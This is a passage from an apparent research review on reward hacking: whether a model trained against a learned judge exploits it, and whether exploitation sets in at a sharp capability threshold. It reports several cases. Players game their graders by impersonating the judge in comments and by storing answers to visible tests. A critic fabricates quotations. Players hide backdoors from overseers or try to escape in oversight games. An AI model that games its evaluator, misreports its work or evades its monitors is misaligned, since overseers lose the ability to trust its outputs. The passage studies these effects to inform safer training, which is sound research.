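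Judges can't use this procedure for many tasks. Two good essays on the same subject will differ, so a judge can't tell how good an essay is by checking whether it matches the judge's own. Gozel reviewed 27 judge configurations in popular evaluation software and excluded three that were for subjective tasks, where committing to an answer has no clear meaning. Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work could commit to a rubric instead. But the judge would still have to decide whether the essay meets each criterion, and the weak judge in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues made its mistakes at that step.

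### Existing mistakes or unfamiliar outputs

Training can raise a judge's false-positive rate in two ways. It can make the player more likely to give wrong answers that it already wrote and the judge already accepted. It can also lead the player to a new kind of answer on which the judge is less reliable, for example because the judge extrapolates badly. Premises 1 and 2 describe only the second way.

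Zhou's main result can be explained without the second. Before training, the judge already accepted 65% of the player's wrong answers, and these accepted wrong answers made up about 51% of everything the player wrote. After training, they made up about 72%. Making the existing accepted wrong answers 1.4 times as common would be enough to produce this increase. In principle, the shift requires a KL divergence of only about 0.14 nats, less than the 0.19 nats for best-of-2. Zhou did not measure the actual divergence, and it could be much larger.

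The test with 16 programs is clearer evidence, because it involved no training and the player could reason normally. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own programs, the gap grew from 0.20 for a single program to 0.59 for the best of 16, while the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Every program came from the untrained model, and selection can make a given program at most 16 times as common, so exploitation can be severe even when none of the outputs are unfamiliar.

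Lyu and colleagues' experiments show why training might find familiar mistakes first. One of their judges accepted a lone brace as the answer to 63% of problems, but the untrained player almost never wrote anything like it. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses fitted any of 14 such patterns, and players that started with such a low rate did not exploit the judge within 300 training steps. The researchers then taught players to produce the patterns occasionally. In the 12 main runs where exploitation followed, the first pattern to spread was always the one with the highest product of the player's initial rate of writing it and the judge's rate of accepting it. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate spread first in only six of these runs.

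In three later runs, the player switched during training from its first pattern of mistakes to a second that the judge accepted more often. A player could start with common mistakes and move on to rarer ones.

Some of Zhou's results could also involve new kinds of answers. After self-play, the panel unanimously accepted 255 wrong answers where it had not unanimously accepted the earlier answer to the same problem. In 117 of these cases, no judge had accepted the earlier answer. Zhou concludes that self-play created the shared blind spot. But the audit used only one answer per problem, so it can't rule out that the untrained player could have written an equally convincing wrong answer on another attempt. The form of the answers did clearly change in the three Gemma runs with inflated pass rates, where the share cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%.

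In other experiments, exploitative outputs do look unusual. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to discard information unrelated to people's preferences. The outputs that GPT-4 identified as exploitative lay far from the starting model's outputs in the reward model's internal representation. Ordinary reward models did not show this separation, so whether an output counts as unusual can depend on how researchers measure distance.

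### A measurement that would tell them apart

Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, is low when a model assigns a text high probability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the starting model's perplexity on a trained player's outputs for two competition problems. The values fell in the lower part of the range for the starting model's own outputs, so training had favoured answers that were already likely. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a similar trend across several benchmarks. Both studies rewarded correct answers, so a player trained against a learned judge might behave differently.

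To apply this to Zhou's experiment, researchers could draw many answers per problem from the untrained player and group the wrong ones by perplexity under that model. They could then measure how often an untrained copy of the judge accepts the wrong answers in each group. If the trained player's wrong answers fall mainly in the low-perplexity groups, and the untrained judge already accepted many answers there, training has mostly made existing mistakes more common. Premises 1 and 2 would fit better if the trained player's answers had unusually high perplexity and the judge's false-positive rate rose with perplexity.

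In self-play the player and the judge start as the same model, but a separate judge would need its own measure of how unfamiliar an answer is, such as perplexity under the judge or distance from the judge's training examples. Perplexity averages over the whole text, so one strange phrase in a long, ordinary answer would hardly change it. Researchers should therefore also check the least likely passage in each answer.

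## Whether the argument implies a sharp capability threshold

The argument concludes that beyond some capability gap between player and judge, exploitation is unavoidable. This could mean at least four things:

- Some exploitation always occurs.
- Exploitation grows with optimization pressure.
- Quality eventually falls.
- The change is abrupt in capability, so that a slightly more capable player exploits the judge far more.

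Good evidence supports the first three claims for some judges. The claim about abruptness needs an assumption that none of the four premises contains.

### What each claim needs

The weakest form of the first claim is about what could happen. Skalse and colleagues called a measure "hackable" if it ever prefers a worse policy to a better one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) reports that they showed no non-trivial measure is guaranteed to be unhackable. But as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, we can know that a measure is hackable without knowing whether the policy that training produces is good or bad.

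Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang prove a stronger result in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, using a model in which quality has several dimensions and the judge rewards only some of them. The player has an effort budget, B, which represents its capability, and divides it among the dimensions with diminishing returns. The judge's weights only partly guide the player. Wang and Huang prove that the player never puts more than the ideal effort into the dimensions the judge ignores, and that quality always falls short of the best the budget allows.

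Suppose quality is the square root of the effort put into clarity plus the square root of the effort put into accuracy. The judge's score counts only the clarity term, and the player gives equal weight to that score and to true quality. The player puts 80% of its effort into clarity, although quality is highest at 50%. With 1 unit of effort, quality is 1.34 instead of 1.41. With 100 units, it is 13.4 instead of 14.1. The loss is 5% at every level of capability, so the theorem holds throughout, but quality keeps rising and there is no threshold.

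Wang and Huang's claim that this distortion is inevitable under any finite evaluation is too strong, because their model assumes that the judge gives some dimensions no weight. A single number can rank outputs perfectly for a given task, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. In the example, a judge that scored the sum of the two square roots would cause no distortion. The theorem applies to judges that leave something out, as most real ones probably do.

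Exploitation grows with pressure only if the judge overrates the outputs that optimization moves towards. Moving far from the starting model isn't enough, as Wahi also notes.

Quality may not fall even when exploitation grows. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt copied a judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

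Quality falls only if the highest-scoring outputs are worse than those with slightly lower scores. Khalaf and colleagues call their main theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as pressure increases. Their "hacking threshold" is the value of a setting, such as N, at which quality peaks for one player and one judge, not a level of capability.

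A sharp capability threshold also requires premise 4, that a more capable player gets further into regions where the judge is unreliable. But this premise doesn't imply that a small gain in capability takes the player much further.

### The tail theorems have no capability variable

The theorems about heavy and light tails describe what happens as optimization pressure increases without limit. Kwa and colleagues raise the score threshold or weaken the KL penalty, and Gui and colleagues increase N. Both apply this pressure to a fixed distribution of outputs.

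Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and the judge's errors are independent of quality. Gui and colleagues show that the log-odds of an answer with a given score being right then equal the log-odds for a random answer from the player, plus a term that depends only on the judge's errors. If the player is right more often, its answers are therefore more likely to be right at every score, and the improvement is smooth.

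The formula also shows that the score at which quality starts to decline is the same for every player. For the earlier judge with Student-t errors, that score is 2.3. About 5% of wrong answers and 14% of right ones score higher, so a better player reaches the decline in fewer draws, but the number of draws also changes smoothly with the player's ability.

When answers are either right or wrong, a player that is right more often never does worse under best-of-N, provided the judge still scores right answers and wrong answers as it did before. This holds even if the judge's errors aren't independent. If we replace a wrong answer in a batch of N with a right one, a right answer that was winning either still wins or loses to the new right answer, whatever score the judge gives the new one. Greater capability can therefore do harm only by changing how the answers score, for example by making the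 wrong ones more convincing. The tail theorems don't show that this happens, so the argument has to assume it in premise 4.

### Where best-of-N can turn down

The turning-point theorem by Gui and colleagues implies that expected quality under best-of-N can decline as N grows only if the quality-by-rank curve Q(u) falls somewhere. The proof is about the effect of one extra draw, which matters only if it beats the current winner and so raises the winner's rank. The winner's rank crosses a given rank u with probability u^N(1 − u), because all N earlier draws must fall below u and the new one above it. The expected gain from the draw is the sum of all the rises and falls in Q(u), each weighted by this probability, so it can't be negative if the curve never falls.

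In the example with three outputs, Q(u) has two steps. Quality rises by 0.3 at rank 0.49, where B gives way to A, and falls by 0.5 at rank 0.98, where A gives way to C. The expected gain from one more draw is:

0.3 × 0.51 × 0.49^N − 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98^N

The first term shrinks much faster than the second. The gain from one more draw is positive up to N = 3 and negative from N = 4, so quality falls with the fifth draw and every draw after it.

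The pattern also appears in the experiment by Gui and colleagues in which accuracy declined when Tulu 3 8B saw only the answers. The answers it scored in the top 1% were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average. When it also saw the question, in its usual place, the top 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average.

### A flaw confined to the highest scores

The part of Q(u) that matters most depends on N, because the weight u^N(1 − u) is largest at rank u = N/(N + 1). That rank is the 90th percentile with 9 draws and the 99.9th with 999. A flaw near the very top therefore has little effect until N is large.

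Suppose two judges have the same quality-by-rank curve except in the top fraction d of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that average quality under best-of-N can differ between them by at most 1 − (1 − d)^N times the range of quality. The factor 1 − (1 − d)^N is the chance that at least one of the N draws falls in the top fraction. The difference reaches this limit if the outputs in one judge's top fraction are all as good as possible and those in the other's are all as bad as possible.

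| N | Largest possible effect of a flaw in the top 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% of the quality range |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

The flaw hardly shows until N approaches 1/d, which is 1,000 here, and then it emerges gradually. The limit rises from 10% to 90% as N goes from about 105 to 2,300, a 22-fold increase. A rarer flaw emerges at a larger N, but the same rise still takes about a 22-fold increase in N.

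The rise from 10% to 90% could look sudden if capability multiplied effective search. If each new generation of players searched as effectively as the previous one would with twice as many draws, the rise would take between four and five generations. With a multiplier of 100, it would take less than one.

The premises don't constrain the size of this multiplier. Wahi notes that training can make extremely unlikely behaviour practically accessible, so training could in principle provide a large multiplier. But that doesn't establish how much each gain in capability adds.

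Testing can't rule out such a flaw either. For any maximum N tested and any margin of error, Gui and colleagues can construct a second judge whose results stay within that margin of the first judge's throughout the tests, but whose selected outputs become no better than average as N grows without limit. For example, a flaw in the top 0.001% of scores can change average quality by at most 1% of its range at N = 1,000, but by almost the full range at N = 1,000,000. A developer who sees quality rising up to N = 1,000 therefore has no guarantee about larger N. The same results fit a judge without the flaw, so they aren't evidence that a collapse is coming.

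### A boundary in the judge's accuracy

In a change of regime, one of the two kinds of extremal Goodhart, the judge is accurate up to some boundary and unreliable beyond it. This seems likely to cause an abrupt change, but a sharp boundary for the judge doesn't have to produce a sharp change in the player, because the player's outputs vary.

Suppose a judge correctly grades answers of up to 400 words and gives every longer answer a perfect score. The player's answers vary in length with a standard deviation of 50 words. When they average 300 words, 2% are longer than 400 words. That share is 16% at an average of 350 words, 50% at 400 and 98% at 500. If the standard deviation were 10 words, the share would rise from 2% to 98% as the average rose from 380 to 420.

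The change is therefore abrupt only if the player's outputs are very similar or move quickly past the boundary. Reinforcement learning can speed up the crossing, because the first outputs to cross get perfect scores and training then makes similar outputs more common. That would be a sudden change during training. A capability threshold would also require that slightly weaker players can't cross the boundary at all.

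### A change of direction during training

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why quality can rise and then fall. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. If there are finitely many situations and actions, the possible policies form a shape with flat sides, and the average reward is a linear function on that shape. Training on the judge's score moves the policy in the direction that raises the score fastest. When the policy reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side, and the new direction can lower quality.

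In a simplified two-dimensional version, the policy is a point (x, y), where x can range from −1 to 1 and y from −3 to 3. Quality is 2x − y, and the judge's score is 2x + y. Training starts at (0, 0) and raises x twice as fast as y. When x reaches its limit at (1, 0.5), quality has risen to 1.5. After that, training can raise the score only by raising y, and it ends at (1, 3). The score has then risen from 2.5 to 5, but quality has fallen to −1, below its starting value of 0.

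Quality changes direction suddenly at the side, but its value doesn't jump. It does jump if we compare judges. If the judge's weight on y were slightly negative instead of positive, training would end at (1, −3), where quality is 5. In an example from the paper with two situations and two actions, the policy likewise "snaps to a different endpoint" when the angle between the judge's reward and the true reward passes a critical value.

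This discontinuity is real, but it comes from a small change in the judge while the player's possible policies stay the same. It also requires unlimited optimization. With the paper's methods, the result at any finite optimization pressure changes continuously with the judge's weights, though perhaps steeply.

Averaging quality over thousands of prompts would probably smooth the change further, because different prompts would have different critical values for the judge's weight on quality. In the example with three outputs, unlimited search ends at C when that weight is 0.60 and at A when it is 0.62.

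We could model capability by letting a better player reach a wider range of policies. In the two-dimensional example, final quality would fall smoothly from 1 to −1 as greater ability raised the upper limit on y from 1 to 3. Quality would jump only if greater ability added a new option, far from the others, that the judge scored above all of them.

In tests on grid worlds, tree-shaped environments and random ones, Karwowski and colleagues found that quality rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They also derive a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards. In the two-dimensional example, the angle is 53 degrees, and the rule stops training once the score's gain per unit of movement falls below 80% of its initial rate. The rate drops to 45% at the side, so training stops there, where quality is highest along its path. The rule prevented a decline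 in every test but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

### A conjectured switch to manipulation

Besides their theorem, Wang and Huang conjecture a threshold in capability itself. They suppose that the player can spend part of its budget making its outputs harder to judge. It would do this only if its budget exceeded a critical value B*. They reason that a player with a small budget gains most from working on the task, but the returns to that work diminish as the budget grows, until making outputs harder to judge yields more.

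The conjecture needs assumptions that the theorem doesn't. One is that the judge never covers more of what matters as the player becomes more capable. Wang and Huang argue that more capable players produce more complex outputs, which are harder to evaluate. This is plausible for long chains of actions, but a more capable player might also explain its work more clearly. The proof is incomplete, because Wang and Huang have not verified that the net benefit of manipulation keeps rising with the budget. If it doesn't, a player could start manipulating at one level of capability and stop at a higher one.

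Even if B* exists, it marks only where manipulation starts, and manipulation can grow gradually from there. Suppose a player with budget B spends m on manipulation and the rest on work, for a reward of √(B − m) + 0.05m. To maximize its reward, it spends the first 100 units on work and anything above that on manipulation. Manipulation is then 1% of its budget at B = 101, 9% at 110 and 50% at 200.

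This changes if manipulation requires a minimum amount of spending. Suppose manipulation earns a reward of 1, but only once the player has spent 19 units on it. At B = 100, spending those 19 units lowers the reward for work from 10 to 9, which cancels the gain. As the budget passes 100, the player's spending on manipulation jumps from 0 to 19 units. So whether there is a jump at the threshold depends on how manipulation works, which the conjecture leaves open.

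Wang and Huang also conjecture a "capability trap", a range in which a more capable player produces worse results. They expect this only if the switch to manipulation is sharp enough, so they assume sharpness here rather than derive it.

### An unavoidable limit without a known location

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier and colleagues argue for a principled limit on optimization. A trained model never satisfies its objective perfectly, because its architecture, its data and the search for good parameters are all limited. Developers also can't write down exactly what they want. Some gap between intention and result is therefore certain. Maier and colleagues want a limit because nobody can show in advance that this gap is harmless, or locate the point at which optimization becomes harmful.

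A gap doesn't establish that quality will fall, since some errors never change which output is chosen. They also recommend one of the shortfalls they list, stopping the parameter search early, as a remedy. Their claim that the breaking point can't be located is partly right. Developers with labelled outputs can find the best N within the range they test, but the result on hidden flaws shows that good performance within that range doesn't guarantee good performance beyond it.

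This argument supports caution about optimization pressure, and it would apply equally to a gradual decline. Maier and colleagues mention a capability threshold beyond which people can no longer contain AI systems, but they don't derive it from their argument about Goodhart's law.

The catastrophe theorem by Marklund and colleagues comes closer to a result about capability. Within their model, it supports the claim that a sufficiently capable agent will unavoidably cause harm unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying its objective. But results for a suitably limited agent and a sufficiently capable one don't show how quickly performance falls as capability increases from one to the other.

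### A discrete exploit that only a capable player can find

The clearest way to get a sharp threshold is an exploit that works only if the player gets many things right. Suppose the exploit requires 20 steps, and the judge scores the completed exploit above any honest answer. If the player completes each step independently with probability a, one attempt succeeds with probability a^20.

| Success rate per step | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that best-of-64 returns the exploit |
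|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 | 0.2% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 | 5% |
| 80% | 1 in 87 | 52% |
| 90% | 1 in 8 | over 99.9% |

Raising the success rate of each step from 70% to 80% has about the same effect as taking 14 times as many draws. Capability therefore multiplies effective search here, and exploitation goes from minor to dominant as the success rate per step rises from 70% to 90%. A one-step exploit would show no such threshold, because even the weakest player in the table would almost certainly find it within 64 draws.

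*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold-like pattern in one coding environment, where visible exploitation appeared only in models that showed a measurable ability to model the evaluator.

Easier exploits could hide such a threshold. If a judge has many flaws, some harder to exploit than others, it would probably lose accuracy gradually as players found the easier ones first. A sharp threshold is more likely if developers have already fixed the simple flaws and one difficult exploit remains that works on most prompts.

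## Experiments that vary the capability of judge and player

Training players of different ability against the same judge directly tests premise 4, that a more capable player gets further into the regions where its judge is unreliable. The first systematic experiment of this kind found abrupt shifts, but its agents optimized hand-written formulas. With learned judges, the player's ability has usually mattered less than the judge's quality. None of these experiments tested enough players to locate a threshold.

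### Abrupt shifts under hand-written rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards and compared each with a true reward that was not used in training. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, which spanned two to four orders of magnitude.

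In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward. The drop was sudden in four of those five (three in traffic and one in the COVID simulation), and the paper calls these sudden drops phase transitions.

In one traffic experiment, the agent controls cars that join a motorway from a ramp. It is meant to keep the average commute short, but it is rewarded for average speed. Small networks merge their cars, which slows the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stop their cars on the ramp, so the far more numerous cars on the motorway never have to slow down. This raises the average speed but leaves the passengers on the ramp stuck.

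This matches one way a jump could arise in theory, when a distant new option scores above all the others. But stopping a car is a simple manoeuvre, so it isn't clear why the smaller networks didn't learn it.

Whether a shift looks sudden also depends on the sizes tested. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark from these runs, with 10 to 23 trained networks for each case. If 12 sizes are spread evenly on a log scale over a thousandfold range, each is nearly twice as large as the one before. A shift between two neighbouring sizes could then be either a jump or a steady change.

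Other measures of capability gave less dramatic results. When traffic agents could control acceleration more finely, the score stayed about the same and true reward fell. Giving the COVID agent better information through more infection testing lowered true reward only slightly.

The shifts would have been hard to anticipate because the flawed reward and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even for the trained agents. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect misbehaving networks by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each of the three detectors they report did little better than chance, or worse, in at least one case.

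These results show that a capability threshold is possible. They are weaker evidence about learned judges, because the many flaws in a learned judge probably differ in how hard they are to exploit.

### Larger players against the same learned judge

Gao and colleagues compared players with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a judge with 12 million, then repeated the comparison with a judge of 3 billion. The larger player started with better outputs and gained less from optimization. Quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both players, and the difference between score and quality was also almost the same, although the researchers had expected the larger player to overoptimize substantially faster. The larger player also drifted less per training step.

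They suggest that this kind of training may work like Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior. A larger player would then begin with a better model of what people write but would not search any harder. They also warn that two sizes could easily miss a trend. (Wang writes that this finding contradicted other internal results, but the footnote in question is about how much data a judge needs.)

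Mahmoud and colleagues found something similar when they repeated their medical experiment, in which GPT-4o-mini graded answers against rubrics, with players of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters as well as the original 7 billion. The training judge gave all three similar scores, but the panel of stronger models scored the larger players higher. The share of newly accepted criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three.

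*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) offers more support for premise 4. It reports on players with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained against a fixed judge. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger players produced better outputs. When the judge reasoned first, the largest player reached the highest peak but also declined earliest:

| Player | Approximate step at which quality peaked |
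|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters | near the end of the recorded run |
| 4 billion | 320 |
| 8 billion | 130 |

Larger players may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, or they may learn everything faster, in which case the 8-billion-parameter player had undergone more optimization by step 130. The paper cautions that its curves don't identify a mechanism. Gao and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by comparing players at equal KL divergence. The decline starts earlier with each increase in player size, from 1.7 to 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the curves show no sign of a threshold. A developer who could stop each run at its peak would still get the best outputs from the largest player.

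### Oversight as a function of the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the capability of both judge and player in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had up to 14 language models play four games in which one model tries to get past another that oversees it. The overseer corresponds to the judge, although it assesses a finished output in only some of the games.

The analysis has three steps:

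1. Every model plays against every other in both roles, which gives a table of win rates.
2. Each model receives two Elo ratings per game, one as judge and one as player. Elo ratings come from chess and predict the result from the difference between two ratings.
3. For each role, the researchers fit a line that relates the rating in the game to general ability. Their measure of general ability is the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

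The Elo formula in the second step is:

P(judge wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((player's rating − judge's rating)/400))

The judge has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when the player is rated 400 points higher. The line in the third step can have up to three parts. It is flat while models are too weak to play the game, then rises, and becomes flat again when further ability no longer helps. The line includes the flat parts only if the data justify them under a statistical criterion.

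| Game | What the player does | Player's rating as general ability rises | Judge's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success of oversight at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | hides its role from five villagers | rises | rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | argues for one of two answers | flat | rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | hides a malicious fault in a program | rises steeply | rises slightly | 10.0% |
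| Wargames | tries to escape from a fictional company | flat | rises | 9.4% |

The gap in the last column is the player's general rating minus the judge's. A gap of 400 means people would prefer the player's answers about ten times out of eleven. In debate, a judge who guesses is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance.

The percentages in the last column are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines beyond this range and assumed they never flatten. They also assumed that oversight happens in steps, where each judge approves a slightly stronger model that then becomes the next judge. Each percentage is for the number of steps that works best, and oversight has to succeed at every step.

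Some of the smoothness comes from the method, because a curve fitted with the Elo formula can be very steep but can never jump. Under the formula, the judge's success falls from 90% to 10% as the player's game rating rises by 763 points relative to the judge's. If the player's game rating rises one point for each point of general ability, that fall takes 763 points of general ability, nearly three times the range tested, but it takes only 76 if the game rating rises ten times as fast.

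A jump could still have shown up in the data, because each model's game ratings come from its own results and don't have to lie on the line. In Mafia, the ratings rose roughly linearly. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest players won no more than about half their games against the weakest judges. But the formula gives each model one rating per role, so it can't represent a trick that works only on judges below a certain level.

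Backdoor Code is the most worrying of the four games for oversight, because the player benefits more from general ability than the judge does. But stronger players won more often only because they more often wrote a working backdoor. The judge was no more likely to miss a working backdoor written by a stronger model than one written by a weaker model.

In these fits, success also doesn't depend on the gap alone, which would require the two lines to have the same slope. In Debate and Wargames the player's line is flat, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the judge's ability. Debate results varied by dataset, though, and on one of the four the judge's rating hardly rose either. The researchers only prompted the players and never trained them against the judges, so these games measure ability without optimization pressure.

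### Twelve pairs of players and judges

Wang added optimization pressure and tested whether the difference in ability between player and judge (the gap account) or the judge's quality (the judge account) determines how fast the player exploits the judge. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 players, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems against judges of various sizes from several families. Before this training, the players solved 33% and 61% of the test problems.

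To measure exploitation, Wang set a threshold for each pair at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The fooled fraction is the rise in the judge's false-positive rate as a share of the largest rise possible. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the larger player, for example, the rate rose from 22% to 54%, which is 32 of a possible 78 points, or a fooled fraction of 0.41. Depth is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, and onset is the step at which the fraction first stays at 0.3 or more for two consecutive five-step windows. The table gives each judge's ranking accuracy before training.

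| Judge | Player | Ranking accuracy | Depth | Onset (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 74% | 0.98 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 68% | 0.97 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 84% | 0.82 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 81% | 0.65 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 89% | 0.37 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 87% | 0.41 | 45 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 76% | 0.83 | 19 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 70% | 0.80 | 34 |
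| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 84% | 0.67 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 76% | 0.99 | 13 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 83% | 0.85 | 17 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 70% | 0.98 | 18 |

Judges that ranked answers better at the start were fooled less deeply. The Spearman rank correlation between the two measures across the pairs was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less deeply, although the evidence for OLMo-2 is borderline. Across families, size predicted depth poorly. Against the smaller player, depth was 0.37 for the 7-billion Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8-billion Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7-billion OLMo-2 judge.

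Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test the gap account, measuring the gap as the log-odds of the judge's ranking accuracy minus the log-odds of the player's accuracy. In the first comparison, the 3-billion Qwen judge had an advantage of 2.40 over the smaller player, and the 7-billion judge had an advantage of 1.49 over the larger player. On the gap account, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long. Instead, its fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion judge, and exploitation went twice as deep. The second comparison went the same way, at 19 steps against 37.

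These comparisons change the player and the judge together. For premise 4, it is more useful to compare two players with the same judge, which the table allows for four judges. With three of them, exploitation began later for the more capable player and went slightly less deep. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, exploitation went deeper for the more capable player, but most of the extra depth came from correct answers that the grading script had misread, and after a correction both depths were 0.37. The more capable player also reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 sooner with this judge, but that is an unreliable marker because most of those runs settled below 0.5.

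Before training, all four judges ranked the larger player's answers less accurately than the smaller player's. The larger player's mistakes were therefore harder to spot, which is some evidence for premise 4. Training did not widen this difference in accuracy.

A player less capable than its judge could also fool it. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge could solve about 60% of the problems, nearly twice as many as the smaller player, but it came to accept 99% of that player's wrong answers.

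Accuracy hardly rose, with no pair of judge and player gaining more than 4 percentage points on average, so none of this was overoptimization in the usual sense. When Wang trained the players on the true answers, the larger one gained 5.4 points but the smaller one showed no clear gain, so the judge doesn't explain the smaller player's lack of progress.

With only two players, the judge's quality and the gap rise and fall nearly together, so the experiment can't formally separate them. Depth correlated less strongly with the gap (−0.30) than with ranking accuracy (−0.69), but the 95% interval for the difference just reaches zero.

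The experiment also provides little evidence about weak judges. Only one judge, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, was smaller than its player, and it was about as capable, solving 58.5% of the problems compared with the player's 61%. Its results were close to those of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but both judges were fooled so thoroughly that any effect of the gap between judge and player would have been hard to see. Wang also notes that testing two player sizes cannot rule out a phase transition like those Pan and colleagues found.

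### A player that overtakes its judge

Kenton and colleagues studied a player that starts slightly weaker than its judge and then overtakes it. The player was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and the judge could solve 66.7% of the test set.

In the baseline, the player's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then declined while its score kept rising. The peak was about six points above the level, near 67%, where accuracy should have stopped improving if exploitation took over as soon as a player surpassed its judge. But the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate, so exploitation was building up before it outweighed the gains.

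The player's methods were crude. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

This experiment can't show whether the gap caused the decline, because the player became more capable over the run but also underwent more optimization, and either could explain the result. A second experiment has the same problem. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, and exploitation came faster. Both accounts predict this, because the change lowered the judge's quality and widened the gap.

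### Debate as a way to strengthen the judge

Kenton and colleagues mainly wanted to test debate. A critic reads the player's solution and argues that it is wrong, and the judge then sees both the solution and the critic's argument. The player and the critic are the same model with different prompts. If the judge gives the player a score of r, the critic receives 1 − r.

Debate raised peak accuracy to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed near that peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, which is 4.7 points above the baseline, so debate recovered 2.1 of those points, or 45%. The stability may matter more than the higher peak, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

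Weaker optimization pressure could explain part of the debate runs' stability. These runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the player to solve problems, so by any given step the player had had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge.

Debate also worked only with limits on the length of critiques. In early runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they stop the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

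With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the player had misread the problem. Letting the player reply raised accuracy with the weakened judge to nearly the level reached with the standard judge and no reply. The reply did not improve accuracy with the standard judge. A stronger player can thus help its judge be more reliable, a possibility left out of the original argument, which assumes the judge's reliability is fixed.

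### Stronger programmers under test suites

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models exploited their scorer less, though the scorer was a suite of tests rather than a learned judge. Coding agents built 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel, and could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The paper measured exploitation as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones.

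All models passed nearly all the visible tests. The difference between the two pass rates was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, but it never reached zero.

Every model's visible pass rate is close to 100%, so the difference has to shrink as models write better programs, as in Zhou's bound. The trend therefore doesn't show that stronger models are less able to find exploits.

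Most of the failures weren't deliberate exploits either. A typical agent wrote separate code for each database command, which passed the visible tests but broke when a query combined several commands. The clearest exploit was a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

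Larger tasks produced larger differences. The 90th percentile of the difference rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, with a lot of variation around the trend. A more capable model might therefore exploit its tests as much as its predecessor did if developers give it proportionally harder work.

### What would settle the threshold question

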